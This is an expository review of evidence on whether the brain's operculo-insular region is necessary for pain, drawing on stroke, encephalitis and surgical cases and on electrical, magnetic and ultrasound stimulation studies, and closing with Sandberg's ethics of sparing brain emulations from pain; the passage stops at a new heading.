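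The pattern as a whole has since proved not to be specific to pain. *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature* tested it against breathlessness and a finger-movement task, and both painless conditions activated it. But neither increased activity in the dorsal posterior insula. Breathlessness is unpleasant and hard to ignore, so this is some of the better evidence that the area is selective for pain. It doesn't rule out a response to temperature or touch, and functional MRI cannot show whether individual neurons behaved differently.

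A distributed pattern fits the mixture of sensations and the scarcity of pain-specific neurons well, but nobody has identified one that occurs in all pain and only in pain. If pain works this way, deleting cells could not remove it without affecting other sensations. Deleting neurons that help produce pain could distort warmth or touch, just as removing one type of cone would alter red and green as well as yellow. Preventing the painful combinations of activity while letting the same cells take part in others would be more selective, but it would require knowing exactly which combinations produce pain.

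## Whether pain survives damage to the region

If the operculo-insular region were necessary for pain, someone who had lost all of it would feel none. Most patients who lost parts of it to stroke, brain infection or surgery could still feel pain, but their pain was often abnormal. Some needed a hotter or sharper stimulus before it hurt, some found the same stimulus more painful than healthy people do, and a few recognised pain but seemed not to mind it.

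### Strokes on one side

A stroke usually damages only one hemisphere. Because the spinothalamic pathway crosses over, any loss of pain should be mainly on the opposite side of the body, so researchers can compare a patient's two hands.

Greenspan and colleagues (1999), in *Pain sensitivity alterations as a function of lesion location*, studied six patients with damage around the sylvian fissure. They measured the temperature at which heat began to hurt and, in four of the patients, how hard a sharp probe had to press before it hurt. Two of the researchers, who didn't know these results, judged from MRI scans how much each lesion involved the anterior insula, the posterior insula, the cortex just behind the insula and the parietal operculum.

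Three patients had raised pain thresholds in the hand opposite the lesion, and all three lesions included the parietal operculum and posterior insula. The other three patients had normal thresholds, and their lesions appeared to spare the operculum. Extensive damage to the anterior insula in two patients did not affect thresholds.

Six patients is a small sample for drawing a conclusion about location. Even if location made no difference, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the three patients with raised thresholds were exactly the three with opercular damage. The team also compared four areas, which gave them several chances to find a match. A person with a raised threshold still feels pain when the stimulus is strong enough, so a raised threshold is not a loss of pain.

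Other scientists have sometimes cited this study for more than it shows. Craig (2009), in *Emotional moments across time*, cites it along with a 1992 study as evidence that small lesions of the upper posterior insula cause "complete loss" of bodily feelings on the opposite side. None of Greenspan's patients had a complete loss, and only half had raised thresholds.

Greenspan and colleagues also tested how well four of the patients tolerated painful cold. Only the two with damage to a large part of the insula tolerated it better with the hand opposite the lesion. The team took this as support for the idea that the insula affects how much pain bothers someone, since tolerance depends on that more than the pain threshold does.

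Reports of single patients vary even more. Birklein and colleagues (2005) describe a stroke confined to the insula that abolished sensation of cold, cold pain and pinprick on the opposite side of the body. *Posterior insular stroke causing selective loss of contralateral nonpainful thermal sensation* (2007) describes a patient who lost only the sensation of nonpainful temperatures. *Disentangling interoception* (2015) describes a patient with an insular stroke who tested normal for warmth, coolness, heat pain and cold pain. A second patient in the same study, with damage to the tracts beneath the insula, had trouble sensing warmth and coolness but no measurable loss of pain.

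Small differences in the location of the damage could explain some of this variation. At Stanford, moving the stimulation by 3 to 5 mm could change what a patient felt, so two strokes described as "posterior insular" might destroy tissue with different roles.

In the largest of these studies of sensory loss, *Insula and sensory insular cortex and somatosensory control in patients with insular stroke*, Baier and colleagues (2014) tested 24 patients with recent damage to the cortex on one side. For each small cube of brain tissue, they compared patients who had damage there with patients who didn't. Damage to the posterior insula was associated with poorer perception of warmth and cold, but they could not link any loss of heat pain or cold pain to damage in a particular place.

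This could be because the posterior insula matters more for temperature than for pain. But only some of the 24 patients had damage at any given point, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate rise in pain thresholds. Baier and colleagues leave the effect on pain for larger studies to determine. Their results are still useful because the damage was recent, so the patients' brains had had little time to reorganise.

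Pain can also be stronger after insular damage. *Roles of the insular cortex in the modulation of pain* (Starr et al., 2009) examined two people with extensive damage to the left insula. Both rated painful heat as more intense than healthy people of a similar age did, and brain scans showed unusually strong activity in the primary somatosensory cortex (SI). When the right leg was heated, the scans showed no activity in the undamaged right insula, so these patients apparently felt pain without detectable activity in either insula. However, functional MRI can miss weak activity, and the result doesn't rule out a contribution from the parietal operculum.

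### Recognising pain without minding it

In 1928, Schilder and Stengel described a patient who could tell sharp from blunt all over the body but did not find painful stimuli unpleasant. Neurologists call this asymbolia for pain. Bergeron and colleagues count about 30 reported cases since then.

*Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) describes the cases most often linked to the insula. Its six patients could feel a painful stimulus and identify it as painful, but their emotional and behavioural reactions were much weaker than normal. They seemed unconcerned about this and unable to learn to escape or protect themselves. Four had lesions in the left hemisphere and two in the right. The lesions varied in extent, but all included the insula, and one was a small stroke in the posterior insula and parietal operculum.

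Berthier and colleagues suggested that the damage had cut connections between the sensory cortex and the limbic system, a kind of disconnection the neurologist Norman Geschwind had proposed earlier. In his account, SII still registers the painful stimulus, but the information no longer reaches the areas that produce an emotional response.

The IASP defines pain as unpleasant, so if these patients felt no unpleasantness at all, they were not in pain, even though they called the stimulus painful. Their cases would then be better evidence that damage to this region can abolish pain than any of the studies of raised thresholds. But the main evidence that they felt no unpleasantness is their behavior, and someone who doesn't pull a hand away may still find the stimulus unpleasant.

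Five of the six also failed to react to verbal threats, so the strokes may have weakened their response to danger in general. Neglect, in which a person ignores one side of space, was common in the group, as was a disturbed sense of their own body.

Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, also caution that many of the six lesions extended into neighbouring areas, that the patients were in the acute phase after a stroke, and that no later study had reproduced asymbolia from insular damage. Most people with insular strokes evidently still mind pain. If insular damage does cause asymbolia, it probably does so only when it cuts particular connections or accompanies other damage.

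*Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* (Ploner, Freund and Schnitzler, 1999) describes a 57-year-old man whose stroke had damaged SI and SII in the right hemisphere. He did not recognise painful laser pulses to his left hand as pain and could only vaguely say where he felt them, but he found them unpleasant and wanted to avoid them. So the unpleasantness of a harmful stimulus can survive the loss of its ordinary sensory qualities. His left hemisphere was undamaged, though, and could have contributed to what he felt.

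### Strokes that cause chronic pain

Damage to the operculo-insular region can also cause lasting pain. Bergeron and colleagues describe five patients, studied by Garcia-Larrea and colleagues in 2010, who had strokes in the posterior insula and inner parietal operculum and had central pain, which results from damage to the brain or spinal cord. Garcia-Larrea's team called the condition operculo-insular pain.

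In tests, these patients were much less sensitive to temperature and painful stimuli. Their other senses were intact. They could feel a light touch, tell where their limbs were, and recognise objects by feel or figures traced on their skin. They therefore had spontaneous pain even though they were less able to feel pain from external stimuli. The spontaneous pain can be severe. Feinstein and colleagues mention a patient, described in a 1956 report, who died by suicide to escape it.

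*Pathological features of post-stroke pain* (2025) found a similar mixture by mapping the lesions of stroke patients with and without central pain. Insula damage was associated with reduced sensation of heat at 37°C and 45°C, and with abnormal pain from cold, including at 22°C, which normally feels cool and harmless. But the maps for both symptoms also included the putamen, which lies deep to the insula, and nearby white matter. A single stroke often damages all of these together, so the association can't show that losing the insula was the cause.

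Dead tissue cannot produce pain, so the pain after these strokes must depend on surviving tissue. This tissue could be at the edge of the stroke, in the same region of the other hemisphere, or in another area that has lost its normal input or inhibition. These cases show that destroying part of the region does not reliably prevent pain and may cause new pain. They don't show that the region is unnecessary for pain, because part of it still works in all these patients.

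### Surgical removal

Planned surgery could give a cleaner test than a stroke. Doctors can measure a patient's pain thresholds before and after the operation, and they know what they removed and when.

Bergeron and colleagues describe a small group of patients who could have provided such a test. In 2016, Denis and colleagues measured sensitivity to heat, cold and pressure in six people with electrodes in the insula. Surgeons later removed epileptically active cortex, including part of the insula, from five of them. In three, the operation involved the posterior insula and the operculum next to it.

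Results from three patients can suggest that removal alters thresholds, but they can't establish how often or by how much. If epilepsy had already impaired the removed tissue, other areas may have taken over its role in pain years before the operation, so removing it would have little effect.

Doctors treated the Lyon patient's painful seizures, which began in the posterior insula, by destroying the abnormal tissue there with heat. Only a test with a painful stimulus, such as heat on the skin, could have shown whether the patient still felt ordinary pain afterwards.

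### Losing the insula on both sides

In all these cases, the other hemisphere could have sustained the patient's pain. Damage to both hemispheres is therefore a much stronger test. The best-known cases come from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that can destroy large parts of the brain.

*Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula* (Damasio, Damasio and Tranel, 2013) describes a patient, B, who had lost the insula on both sides. B fell ill in 1975, at the age of 48. The team found all aspects of feeling intact, though B should have had no feelings if the insula were their only source, as some scientists had proposed.

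Damasio and colleagues suggest that feelings first arise in brainstem nuclei that receive signals from the body. On this account, the cortex represents the same feelings again and mostly connects them to decision-making and imagination. B's case fits this theory, but it also fits the simpler possibility that other parts of the cortex produce the feelings. The evidence about pain specifically is weak, since Feinstein and colleagues describe the reports of B's pain as anecdotal.

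Feinstein's team measured pain much more carefully in another patient, whom they call Roger. Encephalitis had damaged his brain when he was 28, and he was 55 in the published account. He had normal intelligence and speech but severe amnesia, and he could not smell or taste. Across both hemispheres, the disease had destroyed 90% of his insula by volume, 99% of his anterior cingulate and all of his amygdala.

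### Roger's four ice-water trials

The researchers used the cold pressor test, a standard way of causing intense pain safely. They put one of Roger's hands in circulating water at 0°C, up to the wrist, and asked him to keep it there unless the pain became intolerable. He did not know that they would stop the trial after five minutes.

Before each cold trial, Roger held the same hand in water at 33°C for three minutes as a control. A curtain hid the water, and nobody told him which temperature to expect. During every trial, he continuously moved a slider to show either how intense or how unpleasant the pain was. The team repeated the instructions every 30 seconds because of his amnesia.

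Roger kept his hand in the warm water for the full three minutes every time. He withdrew it from the cold water in all four trials:

| Day | Hand | Time in ice water |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 151 seconds |
| 2 | Right | 107 seconds |
| 3 | Left | 54 seconds |
| 4 | Right | 37 seconds |

Roger averaged 87 seconds, compared with 185 for a group of 29 healthy men. His rating reached the maximum of 10 in three of the trials and 8.7 in the fourth. The warm water produced ratings at or near zero.

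Other measures confirmed that the cold hurt. An expert in facial expressions scored the videos without sound, so he could not tell which water Roger's hand was in. He saw signs of pain 36% of the time during the cold trials and never during the warm ones. Roger's heart rate and the electrical conductance of his skin, which increases with sweating, rose only in the cold trials. Roger also cried out repeatedly and on day 3 said he wanted his hand out.

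In a separate interview, Roger showed that he understood the difference between how painful something is and how much it bothers him. For example, he said the finger-prick blood tests he needed for his diabetes were painful but bothered him less because he had to do them. His high unpleasantness ratings are therefore unlikely to reflect a misunderstanding of the question.

These results are very strong evidence that Roger felt pain and found it unpleasant. They are weaker evidence for Feinstein and colleagues' suspicion that he felt more pain than other people. The healthy men's times had a standard deviation of 107 seconds, so Roger's average was less than one standard deviation below theirs. 41% of the healthy men had also given up by 151 seconds, the length of Roger's longest trial. When his facial expressions showed pain, they were about as intense as those of healthy men in a similar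 test.

His ratings were well above the 75th percentile of the comparison group. But the men in that group were on average 29 years old, and the team accept that they need a better-matched comparison. Diabetes also complicates the result, because it can damage nerves in ways that either dull or increase pain.

Roger's loud reactions may also be a poor measure of how much pain he felt. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) reports extensive damage to his medial prefrontal cortex, and people with such damage often have trouble regulating their behaviour around others. That difficulty could explain the shouting, and perhaps the early withdrawals, without any increase in pain.

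If Roger's pain really was heightened, the cause may lie outside the insula. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that the areas he lost normally help control pain. They cite two patients who had surgery to destroy part of the anterior cingulate. In careful sensory tests, both rated painful heat or cold as more intense and unpleasant after the operation than before. Roger had lost almost all of his anterior cingulate as well as his insula, so we can't tell from his case which loss was responsible.

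### How much of the region Roger had left

Roger's left parietal operculum, including SII, was largely intact, so his pain cannot show that the operculo-insular region as a whole is unnecessary for pain. His case is a much better counterexample to the narrower claim that the posterior insula is necessary.

Even that narrower conclusion depends on which parts of Roger's insula survived. Feinstein and colleagues describe only one surviving island of insular tissue, in the upper front part on the left. They argue that it contributed little, because an earlier study by Philippi and colleagues had found it disconnected from the rest of the brain. But the methods section of that study also describes a small island in the left posterior insula, whose functional connections were not tested.

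A remnant at the back of the insula might matter, because stimulation causes pain most often there. But it must be very small, since the two islands of remaining tissue together make up at most 10% of the insula's total volume, and so little damaged tissue seems unlikely to produce maximal pain in both hands. Still, a surgeon can trigger pain by stimulating only a few cubic millimetres of cortex, so the remnant can't be ruled out without testing its connections.

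Signals from Roger's left hand go mainly to the right hemisphere, where he had lost the entire insula and the damage extended into the parietal operculum and SII. He still gave similar ratings for both hands, and his face showed more intense pain when the left hand was in the water. So severe pain in the left hand does not require a working right posterior insula or an undamaged right operculum.

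The left hemisphere may have taken over processing pain from Roger's left hand. Some signals travel up the same side of the body, and others can cross between the hemispheres. In one man whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the hemispheres, heat could still cause pain through same-side pathways, but only at temperatures well above the normal threshold. If Roger's left hand relied on a similarly weak route, its pain threshold should have been raised. Ice water could not reveal a raised threshold, because it is far more painful than a threshold stimulus and most of his ratings reached the top of the scale.

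Roger's brain also had about 27 years to adapt. Feinstein and colleagues think it probably reorganised, but they argue that the damaged areas cannot be necessary, because then no recovery would have been possible. Their argument is correct if "necessary" means that no brain could produce pain without those areas. It doesn't show whether Roger's pain depended on them before his illness, or whether he could feel pain in the first weeks after it. The patients studied by Baier and colleagues had recent damage and no clear loss of pain, which weakens slow recovery as an explanation, but their damage was on one side only.

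None of the patients described here is known to have lost the posterior insula and the inner parietal operculum on both sides. Such a patient may exist, but the damage would be unusual, because a stroke rarely destroys the same area in both hemispheres. Roger's encephalitis mainly damaged his limbic system and left most of his parietal cortex intact. Without a case of complete loss on both sides, nobody can say whether the whole region is necessary for pain.

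### How pain can start in a region it does not need

Stimulating this region can cause pain, but losing much of it leaves pain largely intact. A simple hypothetical circuit shows that these findings are consistent.

Suppose a harmful stimulus sends one unit of activity each to region I and to two other sites, X and Y. Whenever I is active, it sends one unit each to X and Y. The person feels pain if X and Y together receive at least two units. A stimulator can add one unit at any single site.

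| Situation | X receives | Y receives | Total | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful stimulus, circuit intact | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Current in I alone | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Current in X alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Harmful stimulus, I removed | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Harmful stimulus, I and X removed | – | 1 | 1 | No |

In this circuit, pain depends on the combined activity of X and Y. Stimulation causes pain only at I, because only I activates both. The person still feels pain after losing I, because the harmful stimulus also reaches X and Y directly. Someone who had only the stimulation results might wrongly conclude that pain happens in I.

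The circuit also produces raised thresholds if we further assume that I sends on as much activity as it receives. For a harmful stimulus of strength s, the total is 4s with I in place, so pain begins when s reaches 0.5. Without I, the total is 2s, and pain begins only when s reaches 1. Losing I doubles the threshold but does not abolish pain, much as the three patients in Greenspan's study needed a stronger stimulus.

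The circuit only illustrates the logic, and nobody has identified sites in the brain that work like X and Y. It does not explain Roger's heightened pain, because removing component I can only reduce the total. To explain that pain, component I would also have to inhibit X or Y, or damage elsewhere would have to be the cause. The circuit also does not explain operculo-insular pain, in which people hurt without any harmful stimulus.

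Real brains also have parallel routes for injury signals. Van Strien and Hollmann (2025), in *Pain Perception and Modulation*, report that people often still feel pain after substantial damage to the pathways between the thalamus and cortex. This kind of redundancy is an assumption of the toy circuit.

Roger's case also narrows down where X and Y could be. The anterior insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala might otherwise be good candidates, but he had lost almost all of the first two and the whole of the third. Feinstein and colleagues suggest several surviving structures that might support his pain:

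- The brainstem and thalamus, which nearly all pain signals pass through, were largely intact.
- SI was intact on both sides. It had already proved important for Roger's ability to sense his own heartbeat, and it was unusually active in Starr's two patients.
- Some cortex just above the anterior cingulate survived on the left.
- SII in the left parietal operculum was also intact.

### Whether the spared operculum was enough

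The last of these candidates, the left parietal operculum, might have produced Roger's pain without any other cortical area. The operculo-insular region would then still be necessary for pain, and Roger could feel pain only because part of the region had survived. Part of the region could make up for damage to the rest, but losing all of it on both sides would abolish pain.

Some evidence supports this. In Greenspan's six patients, thresholds rose only when the lesion included the operculum, so the operculum may matter more for pain than the insula does. Feinstein and colleagues cite research that found a particularly close relationship between activity in SII and how real a pain seems. The patients with one-sided damage don't contradict the idea, because they all had an undamaged region on the other side.

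Ploner's patient is harder to interpret. He lost the ordinary sensation of pain in his left hand after a stroke damaged his right SI and SII, although his left hemisphere was undamaged. This suggests that one intact SII cannot always provide normal pain for both sides of the body. Roger's did, but his brain had had decades to adapt.

Feinstein's team used functional MRI over several days to try to see which brain areas become active when Roger is in pain, but the painful stimuli made him move so much that the scans were unusable. Even clear scans would not have shown which of the active areas he needs to feel pain.

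A person with complete damage to the region on both sides would be far more informative. If that person still reported burning, unpleasant pain, the region could not be necessary for pain. If they felt no pain but could still describe touch and other bodily sensations, that would be strong evidence that the region is necessary. The cases of Roger and patient B make it unlikely that pain requires the posterior insula, but pain may still require a working posterior insula or inner parietal operculum on at least one side.

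## Whether altering activity in the region reduces pain

Roger's brain had about 27 years to adapt before Feinstein's team tested him. Briefly altering activity in an intact operculo-insular region largely avoids this problem, because the brain has only minutes to reorganise. Researchers can also test the same person with and without stimulation, whereas doctors rarely know how much heat it took to hurt a stroke patient before the stroke.

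A temporary change is usually partial. Stimulating one side leaves the other hemisphere working, and there is little direct evidence of how far activity in the region fell in these experiments. If pain continues, the stimulation may have been too weak.

### What counts as less pain

Stimulation could raise a person's pain threshold, which is the weakest stimulus that hurts. It could lower the pain rating the person gives to a fixed stimulus. Or it could abolish pain, so that no stimulus hurts, however strong.

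Suppose someone's threshold for heat pain is 47°C, and each degree above that adds one point to their pain rating, so they rate a 50°C probe 3. If stimulation raises the threshold to 49°C, they rate the same probe 1, and a 48°C probe stops hurting. If stimulation instead halves the effect of each degree, the threshold stays at 47°C and they rate the 50°C probe 1.5. A hotter probe would still hurt in both cases. But a researcher who tested only at 48°C would see the pain disappear when the threshold rose, and might think that stimulation had abolished heat pain entirely. To show that someone can no longer feel pain, researchers have to use stimuli far above the old threshold.

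Chronic pain needs separate measurement, because it can continue when nothing is touching the skin.

### High-frequency current through implanted electrodes

The most direct test used electrodes that were already in the insula. In *Effects of insular stimulation on thermal nociception* (2015), Denis and colleagues stimulated six epilepsy patients at 150 Hz for ten minutes, then measured when heat, cold and pressure on each forearm began to hurt. They tested each patient on two consecutive days but stimulated on only one of those days, chosen at random. Neither the patients nor the testers knew which day included stimulation.

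After stimulation, the heat-pain threshold rose on the same side of the body as the electrode (p = 0.003) and on the opposite side (p = 0.047). The team made six comparisons, so only the same-side result is significant after a standard correction, which requires p below about 0.008. An effect on the opposite side would be more expected, because the spinothalamic pathway crosses over. The p-values don't measure how large the rise was.

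Thresholds for cold and pressure did not change significantly. Denis and colleagues concluded that the region must be intact for the brain to process painful temperature, but not painful pressure. Their data support neither claim very well, because a patient with a raised threshold can still feel heat pain, and p-values of about 0.12 for pressure in six people are compatible with a real effect.

One patient had a "profound decrease" in responses to both painful heat and painful cold. No experiment described here came closer to abolishing pain, but this was one patient, and the loss was not complete.

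Surgeons later removed the upper posterior insula and neighbouring operculum in three patients. Two of them developed central pain and became less sensitive to painful temperatures on the side of the body opposite the surgery. Disrupting this tissue for ten minutes may therefore affect pain differently from removing it.

### Magnetic stimulation in healthy volunteers

Transcranial magnetic stimulation doesn't require surgery, so researchers can use it on people without epilepsy. A coil on the scalp produces a rapidly changing magnetic field, which induces a current in the cortex underneath. To reach the operculo-insular region, researchers use a double-cone coil, which has two loops that meet at an angle and produces a field that penetrates deeper than a flat coil's.

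In *Deep continuous theta burst stimulation of the operculo-insular cortex*, Lenoir, Algoet and Mouraux (2018) aimed the coil at the right operculo-insular region of 17 volunteers and delivered theta bursts (groups of three rapid pulses repeated five times a second). Before stimulation, immediately after it and 20 minutes later, they measured how easily the volunteers detected laser heat, cold and vibration on the left hand, and how intense each sensation felt.

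The only significant change was that, after 20 minutes, the volunteers needed a stronger laser pulse to detect the first, sharp pain of a burn, which fast A-delta fibres signal. Lenoir and colleagues found no effect on the slower pain that C fibres signal, or on the detection of cold and vibration. Intensity ratings did not change significantly either, so there is no evidence that the pains people did detect hurt any less.

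In a second experiment, the threshold rose at both hands after stimulation with the double-cone coil but not with a flat coil, which Lenoir and colleagues used to reach only the outer part of the operculum. They concluded that the effect came from deeper cortex.

Zugaib and Souza (2019), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation for neuromodulation of the operculo-insular cortex in humans*, argue that this comparison can't separate deep from superficial effects. A coil's field is strongest at the surface of the brain and weakens quickly with depth. Lenoir's team set the flat coil to 80% of the strength that makes a hand muscle twitch, and the double-cone coil to 80% of the strength that makes a leg muscle twitch. The leg threshold is higher because the leg area of the motor cortex is deeper, so the double-cone coil may also have stimulated the outer operculum more strongly and over a wider area.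 Because the cortex folds inward here, the strongest current may not have been directly below the coil.

Another experiment slightly supports the deep explanation. In *Effects of continuous theta-burst stimulation*, Annak, Heidegger and colleagues (2018) aimed theta bursts at SII and found no change in how brain activity increased with the strength of painful stimuli to the face. But brain activity is a different measure from a pain threshold, so the outer operculum could still have caused the change that Lenoir's team observed.

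The stimulation was also risky. Of the 18 people who began the study, one had a confirmed generalized seizure and another had a suspected partial seizure, each during a 20-second train of pulses (Lenoir, Algoet and colleagues, 2018, *Report of one confirmed generalized seizure and one suspected partial seizure*). Zugaib and Souza concluded that the risk of trying this protocol on patients probably outweighs the benefit.

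### Patients with chronic pain

A trial in São Paulo found that stimulating the region can make people less sensitive to heat without relieving their chronic pain. Galhardoni, Aparecida da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Insular and anterior cingulate cortex deep stimulation for central neuropathic pain*, randomly assigned 100 patients with pain from a stroke or spinal cord injury to three groups, and 98 completed the trial. The first group received magnetic stimulation of the right upper posterior insula, and the second received magnetic stimulation of the anterior cingulate. The third received sham stimulation, half with the insular set-up and half with the cingulate one. For the insular sham, staff unplugged the double-cone coil and ran a second coil on top of it so that patients still heard and felt something.

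Patients had five daily sessions and then weekly ones, over 12 weeks in total. In each session, the insular group received 1,500 pulses at 10 Hz, with an MRI scan of the patient's brain guiding the coil. The table gives average skin temperatures at the painful site before the trial and at the end.

| | Insula, before | Insula, after | Sham, before | Sham, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat begins to hurt | 47.2°C | 48.9°C | 47.6°C | 46.6°C |
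| Warmth becomes noticeable | 40.8°C | 42.9°C | 41.9°C | 40.0°C |

The heat-pain threshold rose by 1.6°C in the insular group (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.1) and fell by 1.0°C in the sham group (p = 0.014 for the difference). More than a third of this difference therefore comes from the sham patients becoming more sensitive to heat pain.

Galhardoni and colleagues describe the rises in both thresholds as a pain-reducing effect. But the patients may just have become worse at sensing heat of any kind, since they also lost some ordinary sensation, noticing warmth at 43°C instead of 41°C. Lenoir's team found no such loss of sensitivity to warmth in healthy volunteers, so the two experiments conflict on whether the effect is selective for pain.

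The main outcome, patients' rating of their pain over the previous 24 hours from 0 to 10, didn't differ significantly between the groups. On a related pain score, the average during the study was 5.8 with insular stimulation and 5.1 with sham. Sudden attacks of pain were worse in the insular group, scoring 3.2 compared with 1.4. That was one of several symptom scores, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what a treatment should produce.

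Thresholds could improve without relieving patients' pain because central pain doesn't need a signal from the skin, so dulling the response to heat would do little to relieve it. This trial also lacks some of the usual advantages of testing a temporary change, because it compared separate groups of people and gave their brains 12 weeks to adapt.

The results were better in patients with damage to nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. In *Posterior superior insular deep transcranial magnetic stimulation* (2021), 31 such patients each received five daily sessions of real stimulation and five of sham. According to McBenedict, Petrus and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of the Insula in Chronic Pain and Associated Structural Changes*, 18 patients (58.1%) responded to the real stimulation and 6 (19.4%) to the sham.

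Ciampi de Andrade and García-Larrea (2023), in *Beyond trial-and-error*, suggest that insular stimulation may work better when the central nervous system is intact. Both worked on the São Paulo trial, and they call the effect on ongoing pain "equivocal". But the two trials differed in more than the type of nerve damage. The positive one was a small pilot that measured relief over a much shorter period, and relief that lasts a week may not last three months.

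In 2021, Bergeron and colleagues proposed a trial of permanently implanted insular electrodes. They warned that implants in other parts of the brain gave encouraging relief at first, but that the relief faded in most patients.

### Focused ultrasound

Low-intensity focused ultrasound can reach the insula without exposing the cortex above it to a stronger stimulus. A device on the scalp focuses sound waves at a chosen depth, where they alter neurons' activity without heating the tissue enough to destroy it. This focusing makes ultrasound more precise than magnetic stimulation, although the skull distorts and weakens the beam by an amount that varies between people.

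Legon and colleagues used this precision to compare the two ends of the insula in *Noninvasive neuromodulation of subregions of the human insula differentially affect pain processing* (2024). Xu, Yi and colleagues summarise the design in *The efficacy and mechanisms of low-intensity transcranial ultrasound stimulation on pain* (2025). Twenty-three healthy adults each had three sessions, at least two days apart, with ultrasound to the left posterior insula, ultrasound to the left anterior insula, or sham stimulation. In each session they received 40 one-second bursts, each timed to coincide with a brief painful heat stimulus.

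Ultrasound to the posterior insula lowered the pain ratings. The brain's electrical response to the heat shrank whichever region was targeted, so a smaller response isn't a reliable sign of less pain. Xu and colleagues report the direction of the change in ratings but not its size, so it's unclear from their summary whether the difference would have mattered to the volunteers.

The same laboratory then tested what happens after the ultrasound stops. *Low-intensity focused ultrasound to the posterior insula reduces temporal summation of pain* (Strohman and colleagues, 2024) examined how a repeated painful stimulus feels worse each time. Sixteen healthy adults received ten minutes of ultrasound to the posterior insula, the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate or a sham target on separate visits. Posterior insula stimulation reduced pain ratings during the repeated stimuli. In a second task,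 which measures how far one pain suppresses another, the reduction was small and not statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues' conclusion that ultrasound is an effective way to regulate pain is premature for this target. Their search, which ran to March 2025, found six human studies. Only two involved patients with chronic pain, and neither of those two targeted the insula. *Neuromodulation approaches and applications in the management of post-stroke pain*, a review from April 2026, still describes the clinical studies of focused ultrasound for pain as limited.

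Chowdhury, Millard and colleagues found that magnetic stimulation also reduced pain that lasts longer than a brief pulse of heat (*Posterior-superior insula repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation reduces experimental tonic pain*). The evidence that stimulation raises pain thresholds and lowers pain ratings comes mostly from small samples, and none of these experiments abolished pain.

### Why the same region can cause pain and dampen it

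Clinicians cause pain by stimulating this region at 50 Hz, while Denis and colleagues raised heat-pain thresholds by stimulating it at 150 Hz. The usual explanation is that the lower frequency excites the tissue and the higher one disrupts it, but differences in duration or timing could also explain the opposite effects. A five-second train at 50 Hz contains 250 pulses, while ten minutes at 150 Hz contains 90,000. Clinicians ask about pain during or just after the short train, whereas Denis's team tested the response to heat after the long one.

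According to Bergeron and colleagues, scientists first thought that high-frequency stimulation shut cells down, because its effects in other brain areas resembled those of a lesion. They thought it either left cells unable to fire again or used up their chemical messengers. Scientists now know that the pulses also travel along axons to connected areas, and that stimulation affects astrocytes, support cells that help control the chemical environment around neurons. The reviewers conclude that nobody knows exactly how insular stimulation produces either effect.

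Frequency alone doesn't predict the result in other cases. Stimulating the periventricular grey, an area deep in the brain, through implanted electrodes relieved chronic pain at low frequencies and weak currents but was unpleasant at higher ones. Researchers usually expect 10 Hz magnetic pulses to make the motor cortex more excitable and continuous theta bursts to make it less so, yet both raised heat-pain thresholds when aimed at the insula. Ultrasound can also increase or reduce firing depending on its settings, according to *Emerging Nonpharmacologic Analgesic Technologies in Anesthesia*. The labels "excitatory" and "inhibitory" in these papers are therefore often predictions of a protocol's effect on the insula, not measurements.

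A project in Belgium could help, because it records from the insula while stimulating it. Ricci (2026), in *Entrainment of Pain-Related Insular Oscillations by Intracerebral Periodic Stimulation in Humans*, describes a double-blind, sham-controlled design in which patients receive 60 Hz current through insular electrodes while a device heats the forearm. A pilot confirmed that the tissue's electrical rhythm follows the current, but the effect on pain is still unknown. If 60 Hz reduces pain, it will be hard to argue that low frequencies simply cause pain and high ones relieve it, since 60 Hz is so close to the frequency clinicians use to cause pain.

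Even if stimulation does reduce activity in the region, pain thresholds could rise because fewer injury signals reach the brain. Galhardoni and colleagues describe a model in which an active insula weakens the brainstem's control over these signals in the spinal cord, so quietening the insula would strengthen that control. Experiments in mice support part of this model. Using light to activate the connection from the posterior insula to the dorsal raphe, a brainstem nucleus, made the animals more sensitive to painful stimuli, and blocking the connection prevented this. A similar connection in humans might also explain why stimulating one side of the brain raised thresholds on both sides of the body. If the region partly controls the strength of pain in this way, reducing its activity could make a burn hurt less even if the pain itself arose elsewhere.

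## Whether silencing the region would spare a brain emulation from pain

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Anders Sandberg proposed that researchers who emulate an animal's brain should treat the emulation as if it could suffer, and protect it with virtual painkillers or by leaving out its pain systems. The operculo-insular region seems a candidate for omission because electrical stimulation causes pain there more readily than anywhere else in the cortex. Omitting it would prevent pain only if pain cannot occur without it, and evidence from patients has not yet settled whether it can.

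### Sandberg's virtual painkillers

Scientists will probably emulate animals before people, and some hope that virtual lab animals will replace living ones. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) considers the moral status of such animals uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for deciding how to treat them. Under this principle, as quoted by BioEdge, researchers should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system". Pinching an emulated mouse's tail would then be as cruel as pinching a real mouse's tail.

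Evidence can overturn this assumption. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg gives the example of an emulation whose electrical activity looks nothing like the animal's. He adds that activity resembling an epileptic seizure might also suggest the emulation isn't conscious, though he finds that case more worrying. His worry is justified for pain, because the Lyon patient's seizures were extremely painful. Seizures that spread through the whole brain usually make people unconscious, but local ones often don't.

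Sandberg had suggested painkillers for virtual mice in an earlier talk, according to io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he mentions both virtual painkillers and leaving the pain systems out of the simulation. He told Ars Technica that a virtual painkiller could work far better than a real one, because the programmer would leave out "the signals that would correspond to pain".

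In these interviews, Sandberg doesn't say which signals those are. They could be signals from the simulated skin, or activity in the spinothalamic pathway or the cortex. He didn't need to choose because he was writing about ethics, but an engineer would have to. He also acknowledged a deeper gap in knowledge. A commenter in *Ethics of brain emulation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a draft of his paper as stating that "we do not (yet) have a good understanding of what suffering is".

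### How far off a human emulation is

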